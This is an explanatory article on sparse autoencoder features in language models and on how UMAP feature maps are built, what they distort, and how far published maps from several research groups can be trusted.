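# Global maps of sparse autoencoder features in language models

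## Sparse autoencoders and feature directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break down the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, into parts called features that are simple enough for a person to name. One feature may be active on text in Arabic script, another on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and another on bugs in computer code. A single SAE can have from a few hundred to tens of millions of features. Each feature has a direction in the space of the model's activity, so researchers can compare features by the angle between their directions, plot a whole collection on a flat map, and look for regions. Some have claimed to find large-scale structure, such as features for code in one part of the space and features for ordinary prose in another. The strength of these claims depends on what each point on the map represents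 and on what a map of unrelated points would look like.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it carries a list of numbers from layer to layer, and each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. This list is the residual stream, and its values at a given layer are the model's activations there. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers pass information to all later ones. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google often used in work on feature maps, the stream has 2,304 numbers per token and runs through 26 layers. These numbers are the coordinates of a point, or of an arrow from the origin, in a 2,304-dimensional space.

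Each layer also contains neurons, units that each output a single number. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of input, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and found one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One member of the team then scored neurons and SAE features for interpretability without knowing which was which. The median neuron got 0, meaning that the scorer could not even guess what it represented.

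A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two properties, each either present (1) or absent (0), are stored in one number by subtracting the second from the first. A positive result means the first is present, a negative result means the second is, and zero means neither is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because the result is then also zero. If each is present on one input in a hundred, independently of the other, this happens on only one input in ten thousand, so rare properties can share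 a dimension with few errors.

The number of directions that fit into a space while staying within any fixed tolerance of perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with the dimension. Directions that are not exactly perpendicular interfere, so reading off one property also picks up a little of every overlapping property that is present.

A model can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two properties that lie along perpendicular directions. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both properties, but the directions stay perpendicular. Superposition depends on the angles between directions, which a feature map is meant to show.

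### What a sparse autoencoder computes

If an activation vector really is a sum of a few directions out of a large stock, one can try to recover the stock from many examples. An SAE attempts this in two steps. Write x for the activation vector, with d numbers in it. The encoder turns x into a much longer list f, and the decoder turns f back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

f = σ(Ex + b)

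x̂ = Df + c

Here E and D are matrices of learned weights, and b and c are learned offsets. The list f has one entry per feature, and the number of entries is the width of the SAE. The sparsity rule σ sets most entries to zero, and the remaining entries are the activations of the features. D has one column of d numbers per feature, called the feature's decoder direction. The reconstruction x̂ is c plus the sum of the active features' decoder directions, each weighted by its feature's activation. The full set of features is the dictionary.

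Training adjusts all of these weights, over billions of tokens, to make the following loss small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f)

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. S(f) measures the amount of feature activity, and the constant λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the error. SAEs differ mainly in σ and S. Bricken and colleagues used a ReLU, which replaces negative entries with zero, and took S to be the sum of the activations (an L1 penalty). TopK SAEs keep the K largest entries and set the rest to zero. The JumpReLU SAEs of Gemma Scope learn a threshold for each feature and set activations below it to zero, and S is the number of active features (an L0 penalty). Lieberum and colleagues chose this version because it reconstructs slightly better at a given sparsity and lets the number of active features vary from token to token.

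The length of a decoder column is arbitrary, since doubling the column and halving the activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Lieberum and colleagues therefore rescale every column to length one after each training step. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, divides out the length after training. Each feature then becomes a point on the unit sphere in d dimensions, which is what a feature map usually plots. This point leaves out the feature's row of E, which determines when the feature is active. The Gemma Scope training starts each row as a copy of the matching decoder column, but the two can diverge during training. Two features can therefore have similar decoder directions and still be active on rather different text.

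Dictionary widths range from hundreds of features to tens of millions. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on their 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues trained three on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each of the three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they did not activate on a sample of 10 million tokens. A dead feature still has a decoder direction, so anyone drawing a map has to decide whether to leave it out.

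Claude's weights are not public, and training SAEs takes a lot of compute, so much of the work on feature geometry outside Anthropic relies on Gemma Scope. For that project, Lieberum and colleagues used more than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute and released more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The SAEs range in width from 16,384 to about a million. Lieberum and colleagues call each feature a "latent" to distinguish the learned unit from the concepts the model itself represents.

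McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, extended the set to the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and included some SAEs that differ only in their random seed, the random starting point of training. Anyone can browse features from both sets on Neuronpedia's website. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that the team behind the release has deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs, so the availability of public SAEs does not show a consensus that the method works.

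### How features get their names

After training, an SAE's features have numbers but no names. The simplest way to name a feature is to look at the texts on which it is most active; Templeton and colleagues draw their examples from the top 20. With thousands of features or more, a language model has to do the reading. Bricken and colleagues showed Claude examples of tokens on which a feature was active and asked for an explanation. They then gave Claude only the explanation and asked it to predict the feature's activation on new text, using 540 tokens per feature. They scored each explanation by the correlation between predicted and true activations.

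A feature's label tends to fit best when the feature is strongly active. In the one-layer model, 98% of the tokens on which the Arabic script feature was most active were in Arabic script, compared with 25% of those on which it was barely active.

Shi and colleagues cite an experiment on SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting values. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A sensible label on a map's dot is therefore weak evidence that the dot's position means anything.

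### How close is close?

The usual measure of closeness between two directions is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. For vectors of length one, it is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. It equals 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. If one direction is fixed and another is chosen at random, we can rotate the space so that the fixed direction lies along the first axis. The cosine of the angle between them is then the first coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of the vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/d, and the cosine has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d. *Random Point Sets on the Sphere* (2015) gives a matching bound, showing that with high probability the angle is within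 √(c log d / d) of a right angle, where c is a constant.

For Gemma 2 2B, √2304 is 48, so the standard deviation of the cosine between two random directions is about 0.02, or a little over one degree from perpendicular. But a map contains many nearest neighbors, and each is the closest of many candidates. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) treats such extreme angles separately from typical ones. In a dictionary of 16,384 random directions, a direction and its nearest neighbor would usually have a cosine of 0.08 or 0.09, which is about four standard deviations from zero but still an angle of about 85 degrees. Even a cosine of 0.3 is more than fourteen standard deviations from zero.

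Directions can also be spread more evenly than chance, but the Welch bound, a classical result that Shi and colleagues quote, limits how evenly. Any 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions must include a pair with an absolute cosine of at least 0.019. Nearest-neighbor cosines would be below the random figure of 0.08 if features were spread out, and above it if they clustered. The random figure is a lenient test for clustering because it assumes that every direction is equally likely. Real activations vary more along some axes than others, and this alone could push decoder directions together.

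### Even spacing, and the clumps that replaced it

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues found evidence in toy models that feature directions spread apart from one another. They trained small networks to compress many artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them, for example 400 features in 30 dimensions. When the features were independent, equally important and rarely active, their directions formed regular figures, including opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. The mathematics resembles the Thomson problem of how mutually repelling charges arrange themselves on a sphere. When the features formed a pentagon, making one active more often caused the other four to move away from it.

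Elhage and colleagues were wary of this picture and wrote that some of it seemed "too elegant to be true". They had also tried features that tend to be active together, and these sometimes ended up side by side. Bricken and colleagues say that when they began their own work a year later, they pictured features repelling one another into a roughly even spread, but the features in their dictionaries formed tight groups. Base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, had one feature in a dictionary of 512, three in a dictionary of 4,096, and many more in one of 16,384, an instance of feature splitting. These base64 features lay at small angles to one another. Templeton and colleagues later found similar groups in Claude 3 Sonnet, where the neighbors of the Golden Gate Bridge feature included features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, and those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further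 away.

Bricken and colleagues suggested that related features may clump because they are active together or because they have similar effects on the model's output. For example, the feature for digits in base64 and the feature for its other characters predict nearly the same next tokens. They suspected that the shared effects matter more.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, have since made a good case for joint activity. They recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each chunk of Wikipedia text and trained a small network to compress and rebuild those records. In this setting interference can help. If the direction for "Christmas" overlaps with the direction for "December", then reading off "Christmas" picks up some of "December", and since the two words tend to occur in the same chunk, the leak usually makes the answer better.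 With 200 dimensions the words fell into clusters by meaning. With 800 the clusters weakened, and they came back when training penalized large weights, as the training of language models commonly does. (The months of the year formed a circle, a kind of curved arrangement that also occurs in real models.)

The features in this experiment were known words, and their directions clumped even though no SAE was involved. This removes the worry that SAE training alone might explain all the clumps in SAE dictionaries. The experiment does not settle which of the two reasons dominates in a language model, because the small network was trained only to reconstruct its input, not to predict the next token.

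Reading the roughly 12 million live features in the largest Claude dictionary, at one minute each, would take one person more than twenty years without sleep. A map lets a reader start from one known feature and find related ones. If the clumps of features also fall into some larger order, the map might let the reader describe the dictionary by region without reading every feature.

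## How UMAP turns feature directions into a flat map

Researchers usually draw feature maps with UMAP, an algorithm that places high-dimensional points on a plane so that near neighbors tend to stay near. In *UMAP*, McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) justify the algorithm with topology, but they also describe it more simply as linking each point to its nearest neighbors to form a network, then arranging that network on the plane. For a feature map, the input is the matrix of decoder directions. Each of the smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B has 16,384 directions with 2,304 coordinates each, and UMAP reduces each direction to two coordinates.

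### From directions to a network

UMAP first needs a distance between points. For decoder directions, this is usually cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. UMAP then finds each feature's k nearest neighbors, with k = 15 by default. For a large dictionary, it uses a fast approximate search that can miss a few of them. After this step, UMAP doesn't use the exact distances to all the other features.

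UMAP then turns each neighbor's distance into a weight between 0 and 1. If ρ is the distance from a feature to its nearest neighbor, a neighbor at distance d gets the weight

exp(−(d − ρ)/σ)

The nearest neighbor always gets a weight of 1, and the others get less. UMAP sets the scale σ separately for each feature so that the feature's k weights add up to log₂(k), or about 3.9 when k is 15.

This local scale discards how close a feature's neighbors are in absolute terms, so a tightly clustered feature and an isolated one can get the same weights in the network. Suppose k is 3, and one feature has neighbors at cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, while another has neighbors at 0.09, 0.08 and 0.07. The first belongs to a tight cluster, and the second is about as isolated as a random direction. But the gaps between the second feature's neighbors are ten times smaller, so its σ is also ten times smaller,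 and both features end up with weights of 1, 0.41 and 0.17.

McInnes and colleagues derive this rule by assuming that the data are spread evenly over a curved surface, so any apparent difference in density comes from measuring distance the wrong way. This assumption is awkward for decoder directions, because one thing a reader wants to learn from the map is whether the directions clump together.

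The weights so far are one-way. Feature A may have B among its nearest neighbors while B has many closer ones. UMAP merges the two one-way weights a and b into

a + b − ab

so weights of 0.8 and 0.3 give 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.24 = 0.86. If a and b were the probabilities of two independent events, this would be the probability that at least one of them happens. A weight of 1 in one direction and 0 in the other gives 1. Every feature therefore has at least one link of full strength, however far away its nearest neighbor is, and a feature with no close relatives still gets pulled toward something.

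### From the network to the page

UMAP next gives every feature a starting position and moves the points around over many rounds. It converts the distance r between two points on the page into a similarity w. With the default constants that McInnes and colleagues list, the curve is roughly

w = 1 / (1 + 1.93 r^1.58)

which is 1 for points in the same place, 0.34 at a distance of 1, and 0.08 at a distance of 3. If v is the merged weight of a pair in the network, or zero for a pair with no link, the aim is to make w match v. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy, and the part of it that depends on the layout is

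−Σ [ v log w + (1 − v) log(1 − w) ]

summed over all pairs. The v log w term gets better as linked points come together, so it acts as an attraction. The other term gets better as unlinked points move apart, so it acts as a repulsion.

UMAP computes only a random sample of the repulsions between points. A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, nearly all of them unlinked, and computing every repulsion in every round would be slow. Each time UMAP pulls two linked points together, it also pushes one of them away from a few random points, five by default.

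Damrich and Hamprecht (2021) showed in *On UMAP's true loss function* that this shortcut changes what the algorithm minimizes. The formula above gives the repulsion between an unlinked pair a weight of 1, but with m random points per pull and n points in all, its average weight is about m log₂(k)/n. For 16,384 features and the default settings, this is 0.0012. The ideal similarity for a linked pair is then v/(v + 0.0012), which is 0.993 even for a weak link of 0.17. In effect, the loss is lowest when every linked pair is in almost the same place, and the weights indicate only whether two points are neighbors.

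Damrich and Hamprecht tested this on data from worm cells by inverting the weights, so that the furthest of each cell's neighbors got the largest weight. The map looked much the same, if anything a little better. *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022) reports that the formula as written pushes points apart far too strongly in practice, so the weak repulsion is probably a good thing overall.

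UMAP can distort data that is already flat. Damrich and Hamprecht gave it 1,000 points spread evenly over a ring and started it from the correct layout, but it still squeezed the ring's band nearly to a line. A thin thread of dots on a feature map may likewise come from a broad band of features. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists false trajectories among the known artifacts of such maps.

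### Settings that change the picture

The number of neighbors, k, matters most. Small values bring out fine detail and tend to break the map into many islands, while large values favor the broad layout and blur the detail. For example, in a family of 20 closely related features, k = 15 allows all of their outgoing links to stay inside the family, which may then form an island. With k = 50, every member has to link to at least 31 features outside the family, so the island may well join a larger mass even though the angles between the features are the same.

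Small values of k can also produce spurious structure. When McInnes and colleagues mapped points drawn at random from a solid cube, the map had clumps at low k. They compare this to seeing constellations among the stars, and say the problem becomes less severe with more data.

UMAP's minimum distance setting controls how tightly points can pack together on the map. McInnes and colleagues regard it as essentially aesthetic, so the compactness of a clump is not evidence about the features in it.

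Only the weak repulsion acts between two islands with no links, so their relative position depends heavily on where they started. UMAP normally starts from a layout computed from the network itself (a spectral layout), which gives a rough overall arrangement. Kobak and Linderman, cited by Damrich and Hamprecht, attribute UMAP's reputation for preserving large-scale structure to this starting layout. When they gave the older method t-SNE a similar start, it captured more of that structure.

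The random seed affects both the neighbor search and the sampling, so two runs on the same features give different maps. A map can come out rotated or mirrored, and its axes have no meaning. To test stability, McInnes and colleagues mapped samples from a million immune cells and compared each result with the map of the full set, after rotating and rescaling it to fit. UMAP maps of 5% of the cells matched the full map more closely than t-SNE maps of any sample size. But a stable map can still be wrong, especially if every run starts from the same kind of layout.

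t-SNE works along similar lines. Its user sets a "perplexity", roughly an effective number of neighbors, in place of k. t-SNE rescales the similarities so that they add up to 1 over all pairs, both in the full space and on the page, and then minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The visible difference comes mostly from the balance of forces, with stronger attraction in UMAP and therefore more compact islands.

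*Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review by more than 20 specialists including McInnes, compares UMAP and t-SNE maps of 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia. A language model first turned each paragraph into 768 numbers. UMAP separated the large topics more clearly, while t-SNE brought out subtopics, such as individual countries within a region of text about countries. Someone who saw only one of these maps could form a firm but mistaken idea of the "natural" size of a topic.

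### What two dimensions cannot hold

Some of the loss is unavoidable with any algorithm. On a plane, at most three points can all be the same distance from one another, while in 2,304 dimensions up to 2,305 points can. Most pairs of decoder directions are close to perpendicular and therefore almost equally far apart, and thousands of points cannot be arranged that way on a plane.

If 16,384 points lie on a page and the smallest distance between any two is 1 unit, disks of diameter 1 centered on the points do not overlap. Together the disks cover so much area that some two points must be at least 127 units apart. A flat map of this dictionary's 16,384 features therefore has to show some pairs more than a hundred times further apart than others, even if all the distances in the full space are nearly the same.

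The gaps between islands carry little information. De Bodt and colleagues state that distances between clusters on these maps do not indicate distances in the original data. An island's area and density are also unreliable, because the local scale σ evens out differences in how tightly features are packed. Damrich and Hamprecht cite a finding by Narayan and colleagues that UMAP spreads out dense regions and shrinks sparse ones. A large island on a feature map could therefore be a group of many features whose directions are very close together.

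A map can also misplace points that belong between two groups. De Bodt and colleagues note that on maps of human genetic data, a person whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one continent's cluster instead of between the two. A feature related to both code and legal text could likewise appear inside one cluster, and the map would not show its relation to the other.

### How much gets lost in practice

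The best measurements come from single-cell biology, where each point is a cell and its coordinates are the activity levels of its genes. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbors in the full data with its 30 nearest on the map. The average Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common, was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, two sets of 30 share about 14 members, so more than half of the neighbors had changed.

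The maps also preserved the larger layout poorly. When Chari and Pachter ranked cell types by their distance from one another, the rankings on the maps correlated at 0.4 or less with those in the full data. Within small groups of cells, the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest grew by a factor of 4 to 200. Some of the distortion came from compressing the data to about 50 dimensions, which biologists usually do before running UMAP, but skipping that step often lowered the neighbor overlap.

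Chari and Pachter then trained a network to arrange the cells in the shape of an elephant while preserving the distances between them as well as possible. The elephant preserved distances within and between cell types about as well as UMAP or t-SNE, by their measures. They concluded that such maps are counterproductive even for exploring data.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but rejected the conclusion. They argued that the measures tested only distances, which neither UMAP nor t-SNE is designed to preserve. They looked instead at each cell's 10 nearest neighbors on the map. With UMAP and t-SNE, these neighbors predicted the cell's type correctly more than 90% of the time, compared with less than 62% for the elephant. UMAP and t-SNE kept between 15% and 40% of the true nearest neighbors, compared with less than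 5% for the elephant. A cell's neighbors on the map are therefore usually of the same type, though most of its true nearest neighbors are missing. The paper recommends using the maps to suggest hypotheses and then testing them in the full data.

Lause and colleagues make the stronger case that the maps are not arbitrary, since an elephant-shaped map that mixes up the cell types is plainly worse. But they defend only the clusters, not how the clusters are arranged, so their argument doesn't support a claim that code features lie on one side of the space and prose features on the other. De Bodt and colleagues (Kobak is an author of both papers) found across four datasets that t-SNE preserved the most neighbors. Older methods such as principal component analysis (PCA), which plots the points along the directions of greatest variance, best preserved overall distances. However, PCA's first two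 directions held less than 7% of the variance in the Wikipedia data.

It is also unclear whether the 90% figure applies to features, because cells come in types with many similar members, while a dictionary may contain many features that don't closely resemble any others.

No known study measures how well UMAP preserves neighbors among SAE decoder directions. Yan, Liu and colleagues, in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, warn that UMAP distorts the neighborhoods of Gemma 2 2B features and show an example where it misplaces two music album features that are nearest neighbors in the full space. They do not say how often this happens. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, say their layered version of UMAP preserves neighborhoods but give no number for this, and they plot written descriptions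 of features rather than decoder directions.

Tight clusters of features should mostly stay together on the map. But a feature whose nearest neighbor has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 probably has many others almost as close, and even a slight distortion will change their order.

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), a study of SAEs trained on models of single cells, reports that running UMAP on the decoder directions gave only "structureless point clouds". It attributes this to the directions being nearly perpendicular, with a mean cosine of 0.0007. The structureless map is useful evidence that UMAP does not always produce false clusters. The mean cosine is only weak evidence that the directions lack clusters, because a dictionary of 16,384 features would have a mean of only 0.0006 even if every feature had ten exact copies and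 was perpendicular to all the rest.

### Checks to ask for

Neighbor overlap is the most useful measure of a map's quality. It is the share of a feature's 10 nearest neighbors by cosine similarity in the full space that are also among its 10 nearest on the map, averaged over all features. *HUMAP* (2021) calls this neighborhood preservation and plots it for up to 30 neighbors, and de Bodt and colleagues advise reporting such a figure whenever a map matters to the argument. For 16,384 features, chance would give an overlap of 0.06%. An overlap of 20% would be more than 300 times higher, but the map would still lose four out of five neighbors on average. Quality can vary across a map, so it also helps to color each dot by its own overlap.

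A good overlap does not show that the distances between islands are accurate. The average cosine similarity between two groups of features in the full space measures how close they are.

Readers should also expect to see maps from several seeds, at least one small and one large value of k, and preferably a random starting layout. Across these runs, the same features should share an island, but the island's position can change. Chari and Pachter found that ordinary changes to k could push related cell types apart or merge distinct ones. They also point out that standard software often finds clusters from the same neighbor network it uses to draw the map. In that case, neat patches of color show only that two computations on the same input gave consistent results.

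Finally, the researcher should map random vectors, using the same number of points, dimension and settings. This means running UMAP afresh on the random vectors rather than adding them to the existing map. When Chari and Pachter placed evenly scattered random points into a map already fitted to cell data, the points took on a shape like that of the data. A stricter version uses random vectors spread as unevenly across axes as the real decoder directions, because uneven spread could shape the map even if no two features were specially related. Islands or strands that also appear on the random map are not evidence of how the language model organizes its features.

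## The published maps and what each one plots

To run these checks on a published map, a reader first has to know which vectors the researchers gave to UMAP. Most of the maps probably plot the SAE's decoder directions, but at least one plots text embeddings. For that map, a language model wrote a short description of each feature, and a second model turned each description into a vector, giving similar vectors to descriptions with similar meanings. Both kinds of map show islands of related dots, with a description for each dot. But a map of text embeddings can't show how features are arranged in the language model's activation space, because the dots' positions depend only on the descriptions.

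### Anthropic's maps of decoder directions

Bricken and colleagues published a browsable map in 2023 with their study of a one-layer model. It combines a dictionary of 512 features with one of 4,096, for a total of 4,608 dots. Each dot represents a feature's decoder direction, which has 512 coordinates, one per neuron. They laid out the map using cosine distance and 15 nearest neighbors. A second map adds 16,384 features, and they say its tight clusters confirm that related features have similar directions.

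The clusters on the smaller map come from a second run of UMAP, down to ten dimensions, followed by HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points and leaves scattered points ungrouped. A cluster could have as few as three features. Both UMAP runs used the same distance measure and the same number of neighbors (k), so a match between the clusters and the islands on the map is weak evidence for either grouping, as Chari and Pachter warned in the context of biology.

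The 2024 map by Templeton and colleagues covers the three dictionaries from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. A reader picks a feature and browses its neighborhood, where closeness is the cosine similarity of decoder directions. Near an immunology feature is a group about weakened immune systems. Features for particular diseases such as flu lie to one side of this group, and features for antibodies and then vaccines lie to the other. Features for legal and social immunity form a separate group. The neighborhood of a feature for inner conflict has no clean clusters, though features about balancing tradeoffs are some way from those about guilt and reluctance.

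Templeton and colleagues conclude that distance between decoder directions "maps roughly onto relatedness in concept space". Anthropic described the features to a wider audience as "a rough conceptual map" of the model's internal states. The evidence comes from a few neighborhoods that the researchers picked, so it supports a claim about short distances but doesn't show where distant topics, such as immunology and computer code, lie relative to each other.

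### Maps with an unstated input

*Announcing Neuronpedia* (Lin and Bloom, 2024) shows a UMAP browser for features of GPT-2 Small. The features come from sparse autoencoders that Bloom trained, one for each of the model's 12 layers (*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, 2024). Neuronpedia lists 24,576 features for layer 6, or 32 for each of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. The demonstration uses layer 9. Lin and Bloom call the dots a user selects "directions", which suggests that the map plots decoder directions, but they don't specify which vectors it uses. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the feature descriptions, which Lin and Bloom call "not currently amazing".

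Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (2024) maps features from "an intermediate layer" of Meta's open model. It doesn't state the layer's number, the number of features, or what the dots represent. Many features for formatting tokens, or for stock phrases such as the model's knowledge cutoff date, appear as isolated dots or small islands away from the main mass. Goodfire suggests that formatting tokens often have very large activations, so their features may also be large and therefore far from the others. This explanation would make no sense if the dots were text embeddings, so Goodfire presumably plotted vectors from the SAE. It also requires a distance measure that depends on vector length, which cosine distance does not. If the islands remained after rescaling every vector to length one, size could not explain them. Goodfire also suggests that the SAE and the model memorized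 phrases that recur in every chat.

*Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), an interactive article from Google's PAIR group, presents 16,384 Gemma Scope features as a "global feature map". These presumably make up one of the smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries, from a single layer. The article doesn't specify the layer, the size of the model, or whether the dots represent decoder directions or embeddings of the features' labels. The colors come from hierarchical clustering, which builds groups within groups, and a language model named each cluster. As published, the map is a pleasant way to browse labels, but it can't serve as evidence about the geometry of Gemma's features.

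### Concept Explorer's map of descriptions

Marcílio-Jr and Eler say explicitly that their tool, Concept Explorer, plots descriptions of features. They took 36,864 features from an SAE that the research group EleutherAI trained on layer 27 of SmolLM2, a small open model. They processed 1.7 million sentences and collected the 16 passages on which each feature was most active. GPT5-mini wrote a short description of each feature from those passages, and a text embedding model turned the descriptions into vectors.

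Two features will be close together on this map if GPT5-mini described them in similar words, even if their decoder directions are perpendicular, and features with almost the same direction may be far apart if their descriptions differ. The clusters show which descriptions read alike, and almost any large collection of short descriptions, such as a library catalog, would form islands by topic. Marcílio-Jr and Eler report "coherent high-level structure", which is fair if it refers to the descriptions, but their claim that the layout visualizes "the activation latent structure" goes too far.

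Concept Explorer sensibly reduces crowding by drawing several maps at different levels of detail with HUMAP, a layered version of UMAP. HUMAP first links each feature's description to its nearest neighbors, weighting the links as UMAP does. It then runs random walks along the links, following each with a probability proportional to its weight. From a feature with links of weight 1, 0.41 and 0.17, a walk follows them with probabilities 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11. The features that the walks visit most often become landmarks, and only landmarks appear on the next, less detailed map.

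Each landmark represents a set of features on the level below, called its region of influence. HUMAP defines the distance between two landmarks as 1 minus the overlap between the neighborhoods they represent, with overlap scaled so that its largest value is 1. UMAP arranges the landmarks using these distances, and the process can repeat to produce a coarser map. A user who selects a landmark gets a new map of its region. One landmark for symbols and markers opened into 20 features, which separated into programming symbols, placeholder marks with Java annotations, and list separators.

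Marcílio-Jr and Eler treat a small region of influence as a sign of a rare concept. But the size of the region reflects how many features have similar descriptions, not how often the concept occurs in text. Their example of a rare feature is one for dashes and list markers, which are common in writing.

### Starting from chosen concepts

Yan and colleagues doubt that showing all features at once makes sense, since many are of low quality or respond to several unrelated things. Their tool starts from a list of concepts and shows only the features that match. One list has 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories, such as food and mammals. The other has 1,683 academic topics, which a language model helped to compile. The features come from all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 per layer. By default, the map includes a feature if its description's embedding has a cosine similarity above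 0.5 with a listed concept's embedding. The feature's position depends on its vector from the SAE rather than its description.

The tool also draws a graph called a ball mapper next to the UMAP view, using distances in the full space. The algorithm chooses some features as centers and puts a ball of the same radius around each, so that the balls cover every selected feature. Each ball becomes a node, and two nodes are linked if their balls share a feature. By default, the tool keeps shrinking the radius by 10% until no ball contains more than five features.

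For the everyday concepts, the UMAP plot had two large clusters in the middle layers, while the ball mapper had many smaller ones. Features for food and electronic devices were mixed in early layers and more clearly separated in later ones. One ball on the border between food and animals contained features for sugar, honey and bees.

Choosing the concepts beforehand makes the map easier to read but leaves out features that match none of them. The empty space between food and electronic devices may be where some of those features would have gone. Matching on descriptions also causes errors. A search for "fox" kept returning features for Fox News, with a wolf feature as the nearest neighbor. Yan and colleagues cite this as a relationship in meaning that persists across layers, but it looks at least as much like a confusion between the animal and the television channel.

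The table compares the maps on the points that matter most for reading them.

| Map | Model and layer | Features | What the dots are | Source of region labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer model, neurons | 4,608 (20,992 on the second map) | Decoder directions | Clusters from HDBSCAN |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | About 1 million, 4 million and 34 million | Decoder directions | Researchers' reading of a few neighborhoods |
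| Lin and Bloom | GPT-2 Small, layer 9 | About 25,000 | Not specified, probably decoder directions | Descriptions of single features only |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.3 70B, intermediate layer | Not stated | Not stated, probably SAE vectors | Researchers' reading of some clusters |
| Hussein and colleagues | Gemma, size and layer not stated | 16,384 | Not stated | Language model |
| Marcílio-Jr and Eler | SmolLM2, layer 27 | 36,864 | Embeddings of descriptions | Researchers, by hand |
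| Yan and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, all 26 layers | Selected from about 65,000 per layer | SAE vectors | Categories chosen beforehand |

### How far to trust region labels

A region's name usually summarizes the descriptions of its features, and each description summarizes a handful of passages. Each step can lose information. Bloom warns that the passages on which a feature is most active can be very misleading about the rest of its behavior. A region's name may also fit only some of its features. For example, Concept Explorer's region for "Programming, glyphs, and emojis" includes a feature that responds to "yaml" and "compile" but also to "eyes", "dry" and "nasal".

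On a map of descriptions, an error in a feature's description also moves its dot. When Marcílio-Jr and Eler asked GPT5-mini for descriptions, they marked the active token in each passage with double angle brackets. Several descriptions mention the brackets as if they were part of the original text. The "placeholder marks" in the example above include these brackets, so part of that group probably reflects the prompt rather than SmolLM2.

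Even accurate descriptions are weak evidence that a model has organized its concepts. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. Many of the new features responded to a single token, such as "span" or "nature", and others to seemingly arbitrary pieces of code or LaTeX. When Claude described these features and predicted their activations from the descriptions, the median score was higher than for the real model's features, largely because single-token features are easy to describe. Human scorers, however, preferred the real model's features. A map built from descriptions of the shuffled model's features would probably also have a region for code.

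*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) also starts from a concept, but it lets the user test a feature's label more directly against the model. The user can check whether the feature responds to text about the concept, and what happens to the model's output when they change the feature's activation.

The size of a region is also easy to misread, because it may reflect how common a subject is in the training data. Many of the features on Hussein and colleagues' map concern programming, and they think this likely reflects the training data. Templeton and colleagues found evidence consistent with this when they looked for features dedicated to particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. The more often a word occurred in the data, the more likely it was to have a dedicated feature. The chance reached 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features.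 For the largest dictionary, which had 12 million live features, that is slightly less than once per 12 million tokens.

But the language model and the SAE each have their own training data. Templeton and colleagues used very similar data for both, so they can't tell which one affects the size of a region. If it is mostly the SAE's data, training a new SAE on text with more code would enlarge the code region without any change to the language model. Goodfire trained its SAE only on internet chat data, which may be why features for chat formatting are so prominent on its map.

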